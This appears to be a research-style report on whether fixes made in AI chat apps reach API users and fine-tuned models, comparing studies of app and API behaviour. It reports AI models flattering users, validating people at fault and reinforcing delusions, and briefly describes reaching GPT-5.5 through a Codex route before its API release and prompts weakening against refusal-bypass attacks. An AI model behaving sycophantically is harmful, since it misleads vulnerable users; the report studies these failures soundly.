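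Customers using dated snapshots also missed improvements. In March 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and chatgpt-4o-latest to follow detailed instructions better. It planned to bring the improvements to a dated snapshot "in the coming weeks" but never did, so customers could not get the improved GPT-4o as a fixed version.

These snapshots may not be completely fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used gpt-4o-2024-08-06 as an automatic judge in an experiment on how such judges shape other AI agents' preferences. In eight runs in May 2026, its main measure of this influence averaged 1.18. In eight more runs in June with the same procedure and model name, the measure was exactly zero every time. The study concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance,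 but a fault in the test software or a change in how OpenAI served the same weights could also produce an exact zero in every run. The result is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI replaced the model, but it is a reason to rerun tests on a "fixed" model now and then.

### GPT-4o leaves the app

Withdrawing a model is the most complete fix available in an app, since it removes all the model's faults at once. OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, recounts that users protested and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that GPT-4o would return for paying users.

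OpenAI permanently withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date, though it remained available in some custom versions of ChatGPT for longer. Users had been campaigning to keep the model, and Wu collected 61,846 posts on X from August 2025 to March 2026 that used the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI's notice presented the withdrawal as the routine retirement of a legacy model. But the company had earlier listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, so moving people to newer models would also have served a safety purpose.

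The notice added that nothing was changing in the API "at this time". That was true for only four days, because OpenAI had already arranged to shut down chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17. The version of GPT-4o that people knew from ChatGPT therefore left the app and the API at almost the same time. Three older snapshots stayed in the API. OpenAI scheduled the May 2024 snapshot to shut down on October 23, 2026. The August and November 2024 snapshots will keep working until January 2027, eleven months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

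After OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, other companies could still offer an older version of it, for instance in a companionship app. A person who depended on GPT-4o emotionally could have moved to such an app and missed any protection that ChatGPT's newer models gave. But they could not have got the exact model back this way, because the versions still available predate the 2025 updates.

In an October 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, developers also complained that the January shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI gave three months' notice instead of its usual six, and its schedule does not include a reason.

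Retirement from the app often comes first, but not always:

| Model | Leaves ChatGPT | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | June 27, 2026 | July 14, 2025 |
| GPT-4.1 | February 13, 2026 | January 14, 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | March 11, 2026 | April 1, 2027 |
| o3 | August 26, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for almost a year after API customers lost it. If someone had discovered a serious fault during that year, a fix in the app would have covered everyone still using the model through ChatGPT or the API. GPT-5.1 is no longer in ChatGPT, so a fix there today would reach nobody, although API customers can keep using the model until April.

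### Grok's score changed on the web and stayed the same in the API

It is unclear what API customers received in the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI did not publish that information and nobody seems to have tested the alias that weekend. Researchers happened to be testing Grok through both the website and the API when the website changed.

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models from four companies to rate the scientific reliability of three statements from 0 to 100, answering with a single number and no explanation. One statement was a pseudo-scientific argument, based on the work of the ethnonationalist writer Frank Salter, that migration and mixing between peoples erode an evolved genetic solidarity. The other two were controls: a standard account of natural selection and the refuted idea that children directly inherit traits their parents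 acquired.

The researchers collected answers in four rounds between October 2025 and February 2026. For the API, they used a script to send each question 20 to 30 times at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most probable words. On the web, they typed the questions by hand into the free version of each chatbot, using two accounts and a new chat each time. All the models passed the controls, averaging at least 95 for natural selection and at most 5 for inherited acquired traits.

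The table gives Grok's average scores for the pseudo-scientific statement. SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers varied.

| Model and date | API | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, October 27 to November 3, 2025 | 24.8 | 33.2 (SD 30.6) |
| Grok 4, November 8 to 11, 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 (SD 2.0) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, November 23 to 24, 2025 | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 14 to 15, 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 (SD 14.4) |

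In the first round, the website's answers ranged from 10 to 92. A few days later they were all between 70 and 75, while the API average had not moved. Some change xAI made to the website caused Grok to endorse the claim consistently. API customers didn't get that change and were better off without it, as they were with the April update to GPT-4o.

Scarso and colleagues attribute the shift to a "silent patch" but do not know what it was. On November 7, between the two rounds, Elon Musk reposted a message that cited sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. A new prompt would explain why only the website changed. Another possibility is that the website had started sending these questions to a different model. In the API, Grok 4 Fast gave exactly 70 in all 20 of its runs later that month, and Grok 4.1 Fast gave 70 to 75, the same range as the website, so a router that switched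 from Grok 4 to a Fast model would have produced very similar scores. Either change would have left the API's Grok 4 alone, but only the second would mean that web users had moved to different weights.

By February, the difference had reversed. Grok 4.1 Fast still gave about 75 through the API, but on the website it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. The website average of 5.5 is misleading because no answer was near it. In one run the model wrote 40 and then added a 0.

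The researchers interpret the zeros as a breakdown rather than a judgment, partly because they came without reasons and because Grok's slower modes gave moderate scores with explanations. This is not very convincing, because every model had been instructed to leave out explanations. The zeros could also be the result of a deliberate fix, such as a prompt that tells Grok to reject racist pseudo-science. If so, this is a clear case of an app fix that did not reach the API, where the model with the same name still endorsed the claim with a score of 75. The stray answers of 40 and 42 are consistent with either explanation, and xAI has published nothing that would show which is correct.

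Fifteen web runs are enough to show that the website and the API differed, but the true share of zeros on the website could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The larger number of API runs adds less information than it seems to, because repeated runs at temperature 0 are nearly identical. All the scores are for a single statement, so they don't measure how Grok handled pseudo-science in general.

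Other companies' models also differed between the channels, usually by less and in no consistent direction. GPT-4.1 gave 34.7 in the API and 12.6 on the web in early November. In February, Gemini 3 Pro gave 15.0 in the API and 35.7 on the web, and GPT-5.2 gave almost the same score in both. Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 web runs, on the grounds that a number would lend it scientific credibility, but in the API it answered 25 every time. Anthropic's app prompt may have caused the refusals, in which case API customers did not have that protection. The protection did not last on the web, where Opus 4.6 gave a score of 15 when the team tested it in February.

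GPT-5.1 Chat did the opposite and refused in the API in 6 of 20 runs in November and 3 of 20 in February. API customers therefore don't always have less protection than app users. Their protection depends on how the model behaves under their own prompt.

### Gemini and the German elections

In an older case, a company relied on a filter in its app. In 2024, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch tested chatbots before three state elections in Germany. According to the group's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, it wrote 817 questions on topics such as voting dates and candidates' positions, and collected 598,717 answers between July 29 and September 30.

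Google's Gemini app blocked election questions very effectively. But Google did not allow automated collection of answers from the app, so AlgorithmWatch sent its questions through the API, where Gemini answered them. Before the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on September 1, 45% of Gemini's answers were inaccurate. Before the Brandenburg election three weeks later, 60% were. The increase may not mean the model had become worse, because the later questions were about a different state. GPT-4o's error rate in the API was about 14%.

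Google responded to the early results by saying that people normally use Gemini through its app or website, not through an API. According to Marsh (2024), in *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods*, Google could not reproduce the answers there, and Gemini blocked such questions as intended in Google's own tests. This is a fair objection to any claim that ordinary Gemini users saw these errors, and AlgorithmWatch accepted that they should not have seen them. But it does not help people who use another company's product built on the API, who may not know that Gemini wrote the answer.

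AlgorithmWatch asked why Google did not apply the same safeguards in the API. One possible reason is that a block suits a general chatbot better than it suits some API customers. A newspaper, for example, might want the model to summarize its own election coverage, which a block on the whole subject would prevent. A fix to the weights that made Gemini more accurate, or more willing to admit what it did not know, would have helped both chatbot users and API customers, but it would have been much harder to complete before an election than a block.

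The group reported its findings to the companies and repeated its test before the Brandenburg vote. It saw changes only at Microsoft, whose Copilot chatbot went from blocking about 35% of the questions to blocking about 80%. This was again a fix to a chatbot. Of the answers Copilot gave, 5% to 10% had clear errors. If that rate was the same before and after, the share of all questions that got a wrong answer fell from 3–7% to 1–2%. These rates are for 2024 models and don't show how accurate current ones are.

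### Why GPT-5.5 came to the API a day late

OpenAI treats the chat app and the API differently. It held GPT-5.5 back from the API for a day because API use needed different safeguards. On the day the model launched, OpenAI was still working with partners and customers on the safety and security requirements for serving it through the API at scale.

OpenAI did not specify those safeguards when it announced the delay. One difference between its apps and the API is that OpenAI knows what its own apps are for and which account sent each message. An API customer may send requests on behalf of thousands of people, for purposes OpenAI can only guess from the text. The API therefore needs safeguards that work on the request alone, in place of any that depend on the app's prompt or a user's ChatGPT history.

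Even a one-day gap between app and API access was hard to maintain. In *A pelican for GPT-5.5 via the semi-official Codex backdoor API*, Willison (2026) describes reaching the model from his own software on the first day. Codex's code is public, so he had an AI tool work out how it logs in, then built a plugin that sent his prompts to GPT-5.5 through his Codex subscription. OpenAI staff had publicly encouraged people to use their subscriptions in other tools. Willison wanted this route partly to keep hidden app prompts from affecting his tests. A safeguard running on OpenAI's servers could still have covered his requests, but one written into Codex's prompt would have applied only if his plugin sent that prompt.

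OpenAI has since added more safeguards to the API itself. With GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it introduced monitoring that checks for signs of misalignment, or unwanted aims, while the model works as an agent. The checks run on supported API requests and can stop a conversation for review. OpenAI can improve such checks without waiting for customers to change a prompt or a model name. The moderation scores it added in June rate both the user's input and the model's answer for harmful content, but only if the customer's software requests them, and the customer must decide how to respond to a bad score.

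## How different are the app and the API when someone tests both?

Four studies from 2026 sent the same messages to chat apps and to the APIs for what should be the same models. All four found differences, some of them large, but neither the apps nor the APIs consistently behaved better. None of the studies can show whether a particular fix caused the differences.

### Long conversations with a user losing touch with reality

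In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues tested how GPT-4o and GPT-5 respond to a user who is slipping into delusion. Each conversation opened with one of 14 messages. In one of them, the user has slept for two hours and reports that elevators keep stopping on the floor they had in mind. Kimi K2, an open-weight model, then played a trusting user willing to be led into delusional thinking. Testing each opening message on both models, through both the ChatGPT app and the API, produced 56 conversations of 20 turns each. For the ChatGPT half, research assistants pasted the messages by hand into temporary chats so that one conversation could not affect the next.

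Two assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors (sycophancy, escalation, delusion reinforcement and harmful advice) and four helpful ones (pushback, de-escalation, moving to a safer topic and referral to outside help). They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3. The table shows the average total per reply.

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
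|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviors | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| All helpful behaviors | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to help (one of the helpful behaviors) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behavior through the API as in ChatGPT. It referred users to help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT, but the exact multiple means little because the API score was so close to zero. For GPT-5, ChatGPT instead scored slightly worse than the API on both harmful and helpful behavior.

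The difference between the app and the API is reasonably well supported for GPT-4o but not for GPT-5. The gap in GPT-4o's harmful score is about 2.7 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two sets of 14 conversations. For GPT-5, the gap is only 0.4 standard errors for harmful behavior and 1.8 for helpful behavior, so the app and the API may have behaved alike. The human graders agreed only moderately, but the overall pattern was the same whichever grader's scores the study used.

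One possible cause of the GPT-4o gap is an app-only fix, the router for sensitive conversations that OpenAI began testing in September 2025. Kirgis and colleagues ran their API tests in early October and found no sign that the router applied to API requests. If it was active in their ChatGPT conversations, part of GPT-4o's better score there came from a different model's replies.

The timing within conversations doesn't fit this explanation very well, because a router should step in more often as a conversation becomes more disturbing, which would widen the gap. The API version was much quicker to escalate and reinforce delusions at the start, but after about turn 15 ChatGPT was just as bad. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT recommended professional help early on, then began escalating rapidly around turn 7. A system prompt that loses influence as the conversation gets longer would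 fit better, though the study did not test that. A five-turn test would have made the app look much safer than it was.

### The same API name two months later

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October API results with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark (a standard set of test questions or tasks) they had modeled their study on. The August test took place shortly after GPT-5 launched. They kept only the 14 opening messages that both tests used, and GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations.

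In August, the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's alias scored about the same both times, so a change in the testing method probably doesn't explain the reversal. The requests went through OpenRouter, which relays them to many companies' models, so the comparison also assumes that OpenRouter routed them correctly.

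This suggests that API customers on the alias received a large improvement, whether or not OpenAI meant it as a fix. The improvement may have come from the distress update that OpenAI announced for ChatGPT on October 3, but the October tests took place at about the same time, so an earlier update could also have been responsible. A company that had tested the alias in August and rejected it as dangerous would have had no reason to test it again unless someone told it about the change.

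### The API usually scored higher on benchmarks

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) is the study with the most models. It covers seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and uses nine benchmarks. Six test general abilities such as school math, science and common sense. The other three test social stereotypes, expert knowledge and a form of sycophancy.

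The team wrote software that typed each question into a new conversation in the chat app and sent it to the API within seconds. The software ran every question five times through each channel between March and May 2026. The researchers turned off memory and chat history, along with web search and other tools where the app allowed it. On one benchmark, they also compared results across accounts and found no reliable difference.

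The API's scores were 3.4 percentage points higher than the app's on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did better through the API, by 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash Thinking) to 4.6 points (GPT-5.4 Thinking). The API was also slightly more consistent. Two attempts at the same question gave the same result, right or wrong, 96.9% of the time in the API and 94.8% in the app.

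The results behind these averages vary widely. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a sentence refers to, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API but only 75% in ChatGPT. On the stereotype test, GPT-5.3 Instant did better in ChatGPT, scoring 93.9% against 91.5% through the API. So even for one company's models, the average gap is a poor predictor of the gap for a particular behavior.

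### Copying the app's prompt

An API customer may hope to get a fix by pasting the app's system prompt into their own requests. Wang and colleagues tried something similar. They added system prompts that were circulating publicly for five of the seven systems to their API requests and reran the benchmarks.

The copied prompts barely helped. The average gap between app and API, regardless of which scored higher, went from 6.5 points to 6.4, a change well within chance. The 45 individual gaps published with the study have a lower average, 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, but the conclusion is the same.

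However, the prompts had large effects on some behaviors. The sycophancy test uses pairs of posts adapted from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers sided with the writer of the original post, and the person at fault tells the story in the rewritten version. A model counts as morally sycophantic if it tells both of them they did nothing wrong. The table gives the share of pairs where this happened.

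| Model | API | API with copied prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 32% | 44% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 15% | 27% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 12% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 44% | 33% |

With GPT-5.4, the copied prompt brought the API close to the app. With Gemini it pushed the API past the app, and with Claude Opus it moved the API further from the app. An API customer who pasted in the Gemini prompt would have tripled the model's moral sycophancy.

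Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. One result makes this seem likely for GPT-5.3 Instant. Its score on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible way to continue a passage, fell from 88% to 63% when they added the copied prompt, yet ChatGPT scored 91%. If ChatGPT was using that same prompt, something else in the app must have offset the drop.

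Other settings did not explain the gap either. The team varied the randomness of the answers for four models on two benchmarks, and accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight comparisons. Changing how long the models reasoned made a significant difference in one of eight comparisons.

This is good evidence that pasting in the app's whole prompt will not make an API model behave like the app. It is much weaker evidence about whether copying a single fix works, because a developer with one fault to correct does not need the API to match the app. An instruction against mentioning goblins could work in the API without changing the model's math score. Most of these benchmarks require only a letter or a number as the answer, so they cannot measure problems such as an overfamiliar tone.

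The average would also hide a successful fix. If a copied prompt closed a 10-point gap on one of the nine benchmarks for every model and did not affect the other eight, the mean gap would shrink by only 1.1 points. A developer who copies a single line from the app's prompt should therefore measure the behavior that line was meant to change, and check for side effects separately.

### Which channel is more sycophantic?

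Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, studied sycophancy in more depth. They collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, using posts from the same Reddit forum. For moral sycophancy they used 1,000 matched pairs and asked for a bare verdict. They also gave the models 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and looked for three ways of going easy on them:

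- **Validation:** the answer affirms the writer's feelings or behavior.
- **Indirectness:** it softens criticism or advice.
- **Framing:** it accepts the writer's version of events without challenging it.

Each pair of figures below gives the percentage of sycophantic responses in the API, then in the app.

| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Moral sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 96 → 96 | 75 → 92 | 63 → 93 | 20 → 45 |
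| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82 → 93 | 33 → 64 | 45 → 60 | 22 → 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74 → 89 | 39 → 61 | 63 → 59 | 11 → 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89 → 90 | 40 → 46 | 62 → 63 | 82 → 43 |

Averaged over the four measures, the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps were more sycophantic than their APIs. The researchers suggest this is because companies instruct their apps to be warm and supportive, which could make the models more reluctant to criticize. That is plausible, but the study could not test it because it did not vary the instructions.

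DeepSeek was the exception, with a moral sycophancy rate of 82.3% in the API and 43% in the app, the largest difference in the study. Someone who tried DeepSeek's chatbot and then built an advice service on its API would have got almost twice as much moral sycophancy as they expected.

Klem and Peters speculate that an emphasis on social harmony in Chinese culture may partly explain DeepSeek's result. This isn't convincing, because the same Chinese company provides both the app and the API. The score may not reflect a tendency to please users, since a model that clears nearly everyone of blame, whatever the story, would also score close to 100%. Whatever the cause, a different prompt or different weights could have made the model less lenient in the app.

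The figures for moral sycophancy are the most trustworthy because they come directly from the models' verdicts. GPT-4o judged the other three measures, and its judgments agreed poorly with people's. In a check of 100 responses, two human annotators found the framing problem in 31% and 36% of them, while GPT-4o found it in 53%. The true rates are therefore probably lower than those in the table. The differences between app and API could still be right if GPT-4o made the same mistakes in both, but differences in style might also have affected its judgments. Some validation is also just kindness, even toward a person who behaved badly, so not all of it is sycophancy.

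Wang and colleagues used pairs from the same source, so the two studies can be compared. Both teams found Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash more morally sycophantic in the app than in the API, but their results differed for GPT-5.3. Wang and colleagues measured 32% in the API and 29% in ChatGPT, while Klem and Peters measured 20% and 45%.

Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 15-point gap between the two ChatGPT figures, since Wang and colleagues' 100 pairs give a margin of error of about 9 points. The studies may have worded their instructions differently or used different kinds of accounts, or OpenAI may have changed something in ChatGPT. Klem and Peters collected their verdicts just after GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default, so they had to select the older model explicitly. A developer who relied on only one study could easily draw the wrong conclusion about ChatGPT.

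### Health questions and a change of model

In April 2026, Pu, Chang and colleagues put 50 patient questions from a medical website to ChatGPT and the API, asking each question three times (*Challenges of Auditing*, 2026). They tested two models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Several of the differences they found between the app and the API with GPT-5.3 Instant reversed with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

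| Average for each answer | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level (US school grade) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| List items per 100 words | 4.1 | 6.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Share that asked the patient for more information | 54% | 76% | 77% | 52% |
| Conditions, tests, treatments and referrals added | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 | 6.7 |

With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT's answers were easier to read than the API's and more likely to include a follow-up question, which can matter when a patient has left out an important symptom. With GPT-5.4, both differences were reversed. The API's answers were also more likely to state a limitation using the words "I can't" or "I cannot" (42%, against 25% for ChatGPT).

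The new version may not have caused the reversal by itself. GPT-5.3 answered quickly and without tools, while GPT-5.4 reasoned at length and could search the web. Either change could affect the app and the API differently. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that a difference measured on one model will hold for its successor.

The medical content varied less than the style. Pu and colleagues compared pairs of answers by the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals they added to the patient's question. On average, two GPT-5.3 answers shared 65% of these items when they came from the same channel and 62% when they came from different channels. The channels did not differ detectably in the kind of care they mentioned, from self-care to calling 911. The researchers did not grade whether the advice was correct, so the study cannot show which channel was safer for patients.

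In August, the team repeated the test with Health in ChatGPT, a part of the app for which OpenAI reports additional health-focused training. Its answers were much like ordinary ChatGPT's, but it switched on for only 42 of the 50 questions, even though the researchers selected it every time. The other eight questions were about someone else's health. An improvement made only in this part of the app could therefore miss a parent asking ChatGPT about a sick child, as well as everyone using the API.

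### Why a difference today does not reveal where a fix went

In all these comparisons, nobody outside the companies knows whether the app and the API were using the same weights. *Silent Updates* (2026), a review of what AI providers disclose, looked at seven companies that offer both a chatbot and an API. None of them revealed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using at a given time. OpenAI did state that gpt-5-chat-latest pointed to the version of GPT-5 in ChatGPT, but researchers had no way to verify this.

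The API results also come from a model without the instructions a real product would give it. Wang and colleagues sent their main API requests without a system prompt, as did Pu and colleagues.

Even if the weights were known to be identical, a single comparison could not show whether a fix had reached the API. Let $q_{\text{app}}$ and $q_{\text{API}}$ be the rates of some unwanted behavior before a fix, and $q'_{\text{app}}$ and $q'_{\text{API}}$ the rates afterwards. The gap that a researcher finds after the fix is

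$$q'_{\text{API}} - q'_{\text{app}} = (q_{\text{API}} - q_{\text{app}}) + (q_{\text{app}} - q'_{\text{app}}) - (q_{\text{API}} - q'_{\text{API}})$$

The first term on the right is the gap that already existed, the second is the improvement in the app, and the third is the improvement in the API. A study that measures both channels only once gets the total but can't separate the three. In this invented example, the unwanted behavior now appears in 10% of the app's answers and 20% of the API's, but several combinations of the three terms could have produced that gap.

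| What happened | App, before → now | API, before → now |
|---|---|---|
| The fix reached only the app | 20% → 10% | 20% → 20% |
| The fix reached both channels | 20% → 10% | 30% → 20% |
| There was no fix | 10% → 10% | 20% → 20% |

Equal rates would be just as hard to interpret. They could mean that the fix reached both channels, that it reached neither, or that the app was worse than the API until the fix made them equal.

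Testing both channels before and after the fix would supply the missing numbers. If the app improved and the API did not, the fix probably applied only to the app. If both improved, new weights or a safeguard on the company's servers would be a likely cause. The researchers could also test a dated snapshot that should not have changed. If its results also changed, they would have reason to suspect their own test.

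Scarso and colleagues came closest to testing a known fix in both the app and the API. They found that Grok's answers changed on the website and stayed the same in the API, but they had not planned their test around a known fix.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same political questions to chatbots every day for 30 days. On September 27, 2026, about halfway through, the French company Mistral moved its chatbot to a new version of the product, which users saw mainly as a renamed option. The chatbot's judgments abruptly became more cautious. On five of eight measures, every daily result after the switch fell outside the range of the earlier results. Daily results from Mistral's API over the same period could show whether developers' customers also got the more cautious answers.

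Testing on many days also protects against mistaking ordinary variation for a fix. In the same study, Claude Opus 5 gave unusual answers on five of the nine days before Anthropic released its successor, Opus 5.5. Someone who had tested once before the release and once after could have seen a large change or hardly any, depending on the day they chose.

Researchers also need enough answers to detect the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier studies of changing models, including the one by Kirgis and colleagues, for not stating how small a change they could detect. If a fault appears in about 20% of answers, and a researcher collects 100 answers from each channel before a fix and 100 after, the standard error of the difference between the two improvements is about 8 points. A fix that removed half the bad answers in the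 app and none in the API would produce a difference of 10 points, which could easily be chance. With 1,000 answers in each group, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, and the same result would be convincing.

The hardest part is often getting the "before" measurements, because companies seldom announce a behavior fix in advance. *Silent Updates* found that only two of nine providers explicitly flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes, and notes often appear after the change. By then nobody can test the old version of the app, so the comparison is possible only if somebody was already testing the app and the API regularly.

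## What happens to customers who fine-tuned the model before the fix?

Customers who fine-tuned the model before the fix keep the old behavior, because correcting the provider's base model does not change the copy they trained. To get rid of that behavior, they must fine-tune the corrected model, correct their own copy some other way, or stop using it.

Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights when the customer starts, and let $\Delta$ be the change that the customer's training makes to them. Months later the provider trains away an unwanted behavior, which changes the base by $\delta$. The two of them are now running

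$$\text{provider: } \theta_0 + \delta \qquad\qquad \text{customer: } \theta_0 + \Delta$$

The customer's weights contain no $\delta$, however well the correction works.

### A support bot with an old habit

Suppose a company selling dishwashers fine-tunes a model on 2,000 of its support chats, so its bot knows the product names and writes short, friendly replies. The base model tends to agree with whatever the user believes. When someone insists that a blocked filter is a broken pump, it agrees 20% of the time. Few of the support chats contain such disputes, so the training barely changes this tendency, and the fine-tuned bot agrees with 18% of wrong diagnoses.

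The provider then lowers the rate in its base model to 4%, but the dishwasher bot still tells 18% of the people who make this mistake to buy a pump they don't need.

The surest remedy is to fine-tune the corrected base on the same chats, which produces $\theta_0 + \delta + \Delta'$. The new change $\Delta'$ differs somewhat from $\Delta$ because the training starts from different weights. Retraining one bot takes fairly little computing. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives about four hours on one Nvidia A100 chip as an example for a moderately sized dataset. At that rate, a business with 2,000 such models would need about 8,000 hours. The company must also still have its training data, and it must test the new bot before using it.

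A new line in the bot's system prompt is quicker, and so is a filter on its answers. The company could tell the bot to check every diagnosis against the manual and to say so when the user is wrong. But prompts can lose their effect in long conversations. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tested a safety prompt on a small open-weight model against attempts to get around its refusals. The prompt worked well when the attack came soon after it. When the researchers inserted long passages from old books between the two, the prompt helped less and less, until the model did worse than with the same passages and no prompt. A support chat is usually short, so this matters less for the dishwasher bot than for an agent that works for hours.

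The company can also train its existing bot a little further on examples of the right behavior. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer can start a training job from an earlier fine-tuned model. A job needs at least 10 examples, and OpenAI sees improvements with 50 to 100. A hundred chats in which the bot politely corrects a wrong diagnosis might be enough. But the company has to make this fix itself, so it must first know about the fault.

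### Adding the provider's correction to the customer's weights

The last option is to add the correction to the fine-tuned model directly, without any training:

$$\theta_0 + \Delta + \delta$$

The customer gets the same weights by adding the correction $\delta$ to its own model or by adding its fine-tuning change $\Delta$ to the corrected base. For example, if the base has only two weights, $(0.50,\ 0.20)$, the customer's training might add $0.10$ to the first and the correction might subtract $0.05$ from the second. The result is $(0.60,\ 0.15)$, which includes both changes in full.

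In a real model both changes affect many of the same weights, and the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of the others. Let $g(\theta)$ be the rate at which a model agrees with wrong diagnoses. For small changes,

$$g(\theta_0 + \Delta + \delta) \approx g(\theta_0 + \Delta) + \big[g(\theta_0 + \delta) - g(\theta_0)\big] + \Delta^{\top} H \delta$$

The bracket is the provider's improvement to its own base model. The last term is the interference between the two changes. In it, $H$ (the matrix of second derivatives of $g$ at $\theta_0$) describes how changing one weight alters the effect of changing another. For the dishwasher bot, the formula gives 18% + (4% − 20%) = 2%, plus the interference. If the interference is 10 percentage points, the bot still agrees with 12% of wrong diagnoses. Interference can also make the bot worse at the customer's task, for instance by making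 it confuse product names.

The addition therefore needs three things:

- **The same architecture.** Each number in $\delta$ needs a matching weight in the customer's model.
- **A shared starting point.** Both changes should start from the same weights, or from weights that are close together.
- **Little interference.** Neither change should undo much of the other.

New models often fail the first condition. *Heirloom* (2026) describes an upgrade in which the new base has fewer layers than the old one, uses a different mechanism in three out of every four layers, and has a larger vocabulary with different numbering. The customization is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software adds to the base when the model runs. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the adapter has 17.4 million, or about 1% as many. It attaches to parts of the old model that have no exact counterpart in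 the new one.

Researchers are developing ways to transfer such changes between models. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes moving adapters between families such as Llama and Gemma without training data. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) moves weight changes between models of different sizes, and tests the method on image models and T5, an older family of language models.

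### How well the addition works

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the customer's situation in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3.0 8B Instruct separately on three languages, then added each set of weight changes to the newer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without further training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on a multiple-choice knowledge test in each language.

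| Language | Llama 3.0, fine-tuned | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1 plus the old change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| Turkish | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |

For Turkish and Malagasy, the old customization carried over in full. For Sinhala, it didn't help, because the new model was already better than the old fine-tuned one, but adding it did little harm.

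Lin and colleagues also transferred improvements from the newer version to the older one. They added everything Llama 3.1 had learned in post-training to Llama 3.0 as it was before post-training. The result scored 44.7% on a set of hard math problems, compared with 28.8% for Llama 3.0's own post-trained version and 50.3% for Llama 3.1's, so it got about three-quarters of the improvement without any training. But on graduate-level science questions it scored 25.9%, worse than the old post-trained version's 31.5%. A provider's correction could likewise improve one behavior of a fine-tuned model and harm another.

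The same study shows that the addition can make a model much worse. The researchers took five snapshots from the training of one model, OLMo 2 7B, trained each on the same math examples, and added the resulting changes to the other snapshots. The last snapshot originally solved 65.5% of a set of school math problems. Adding the change learned on the snapshot just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly better than training the last snapshot directly (75.5%). Adding the change learned on the earliest snapshot cut the score to 19.6%. All five snapshots have the same architecture, so a matching architecture doesn't guarantee that the addition will work.

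Even the bad sum was a usable starting point, reaching 78.6% after further training on the math examples. A customer who can do some training may therefore benefit from adding the old change first.

To study what happens to adapters when a provider updates the base model, Xu and colleagues simulated an update by training Llama 3.1 8B on a large general dataset. Combining the update and the old adapter at full strength gave 35.6% accuracy at sorting newsgroup posts into 20 topics and 52.4% on a general knowledge test. When they searched for better strengths, the scores rose to 77.2% and 73.4%. The best settings nearly doubled the adapter's strength and reduced the update's to 0.6 for the first task and 0.3 for the second.

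If the update contains a behavior fix, the setting that is best for the customer's task may remove much of that fix. A customer who tunes the strengths should measure the unwanted behavior as well as task performance.

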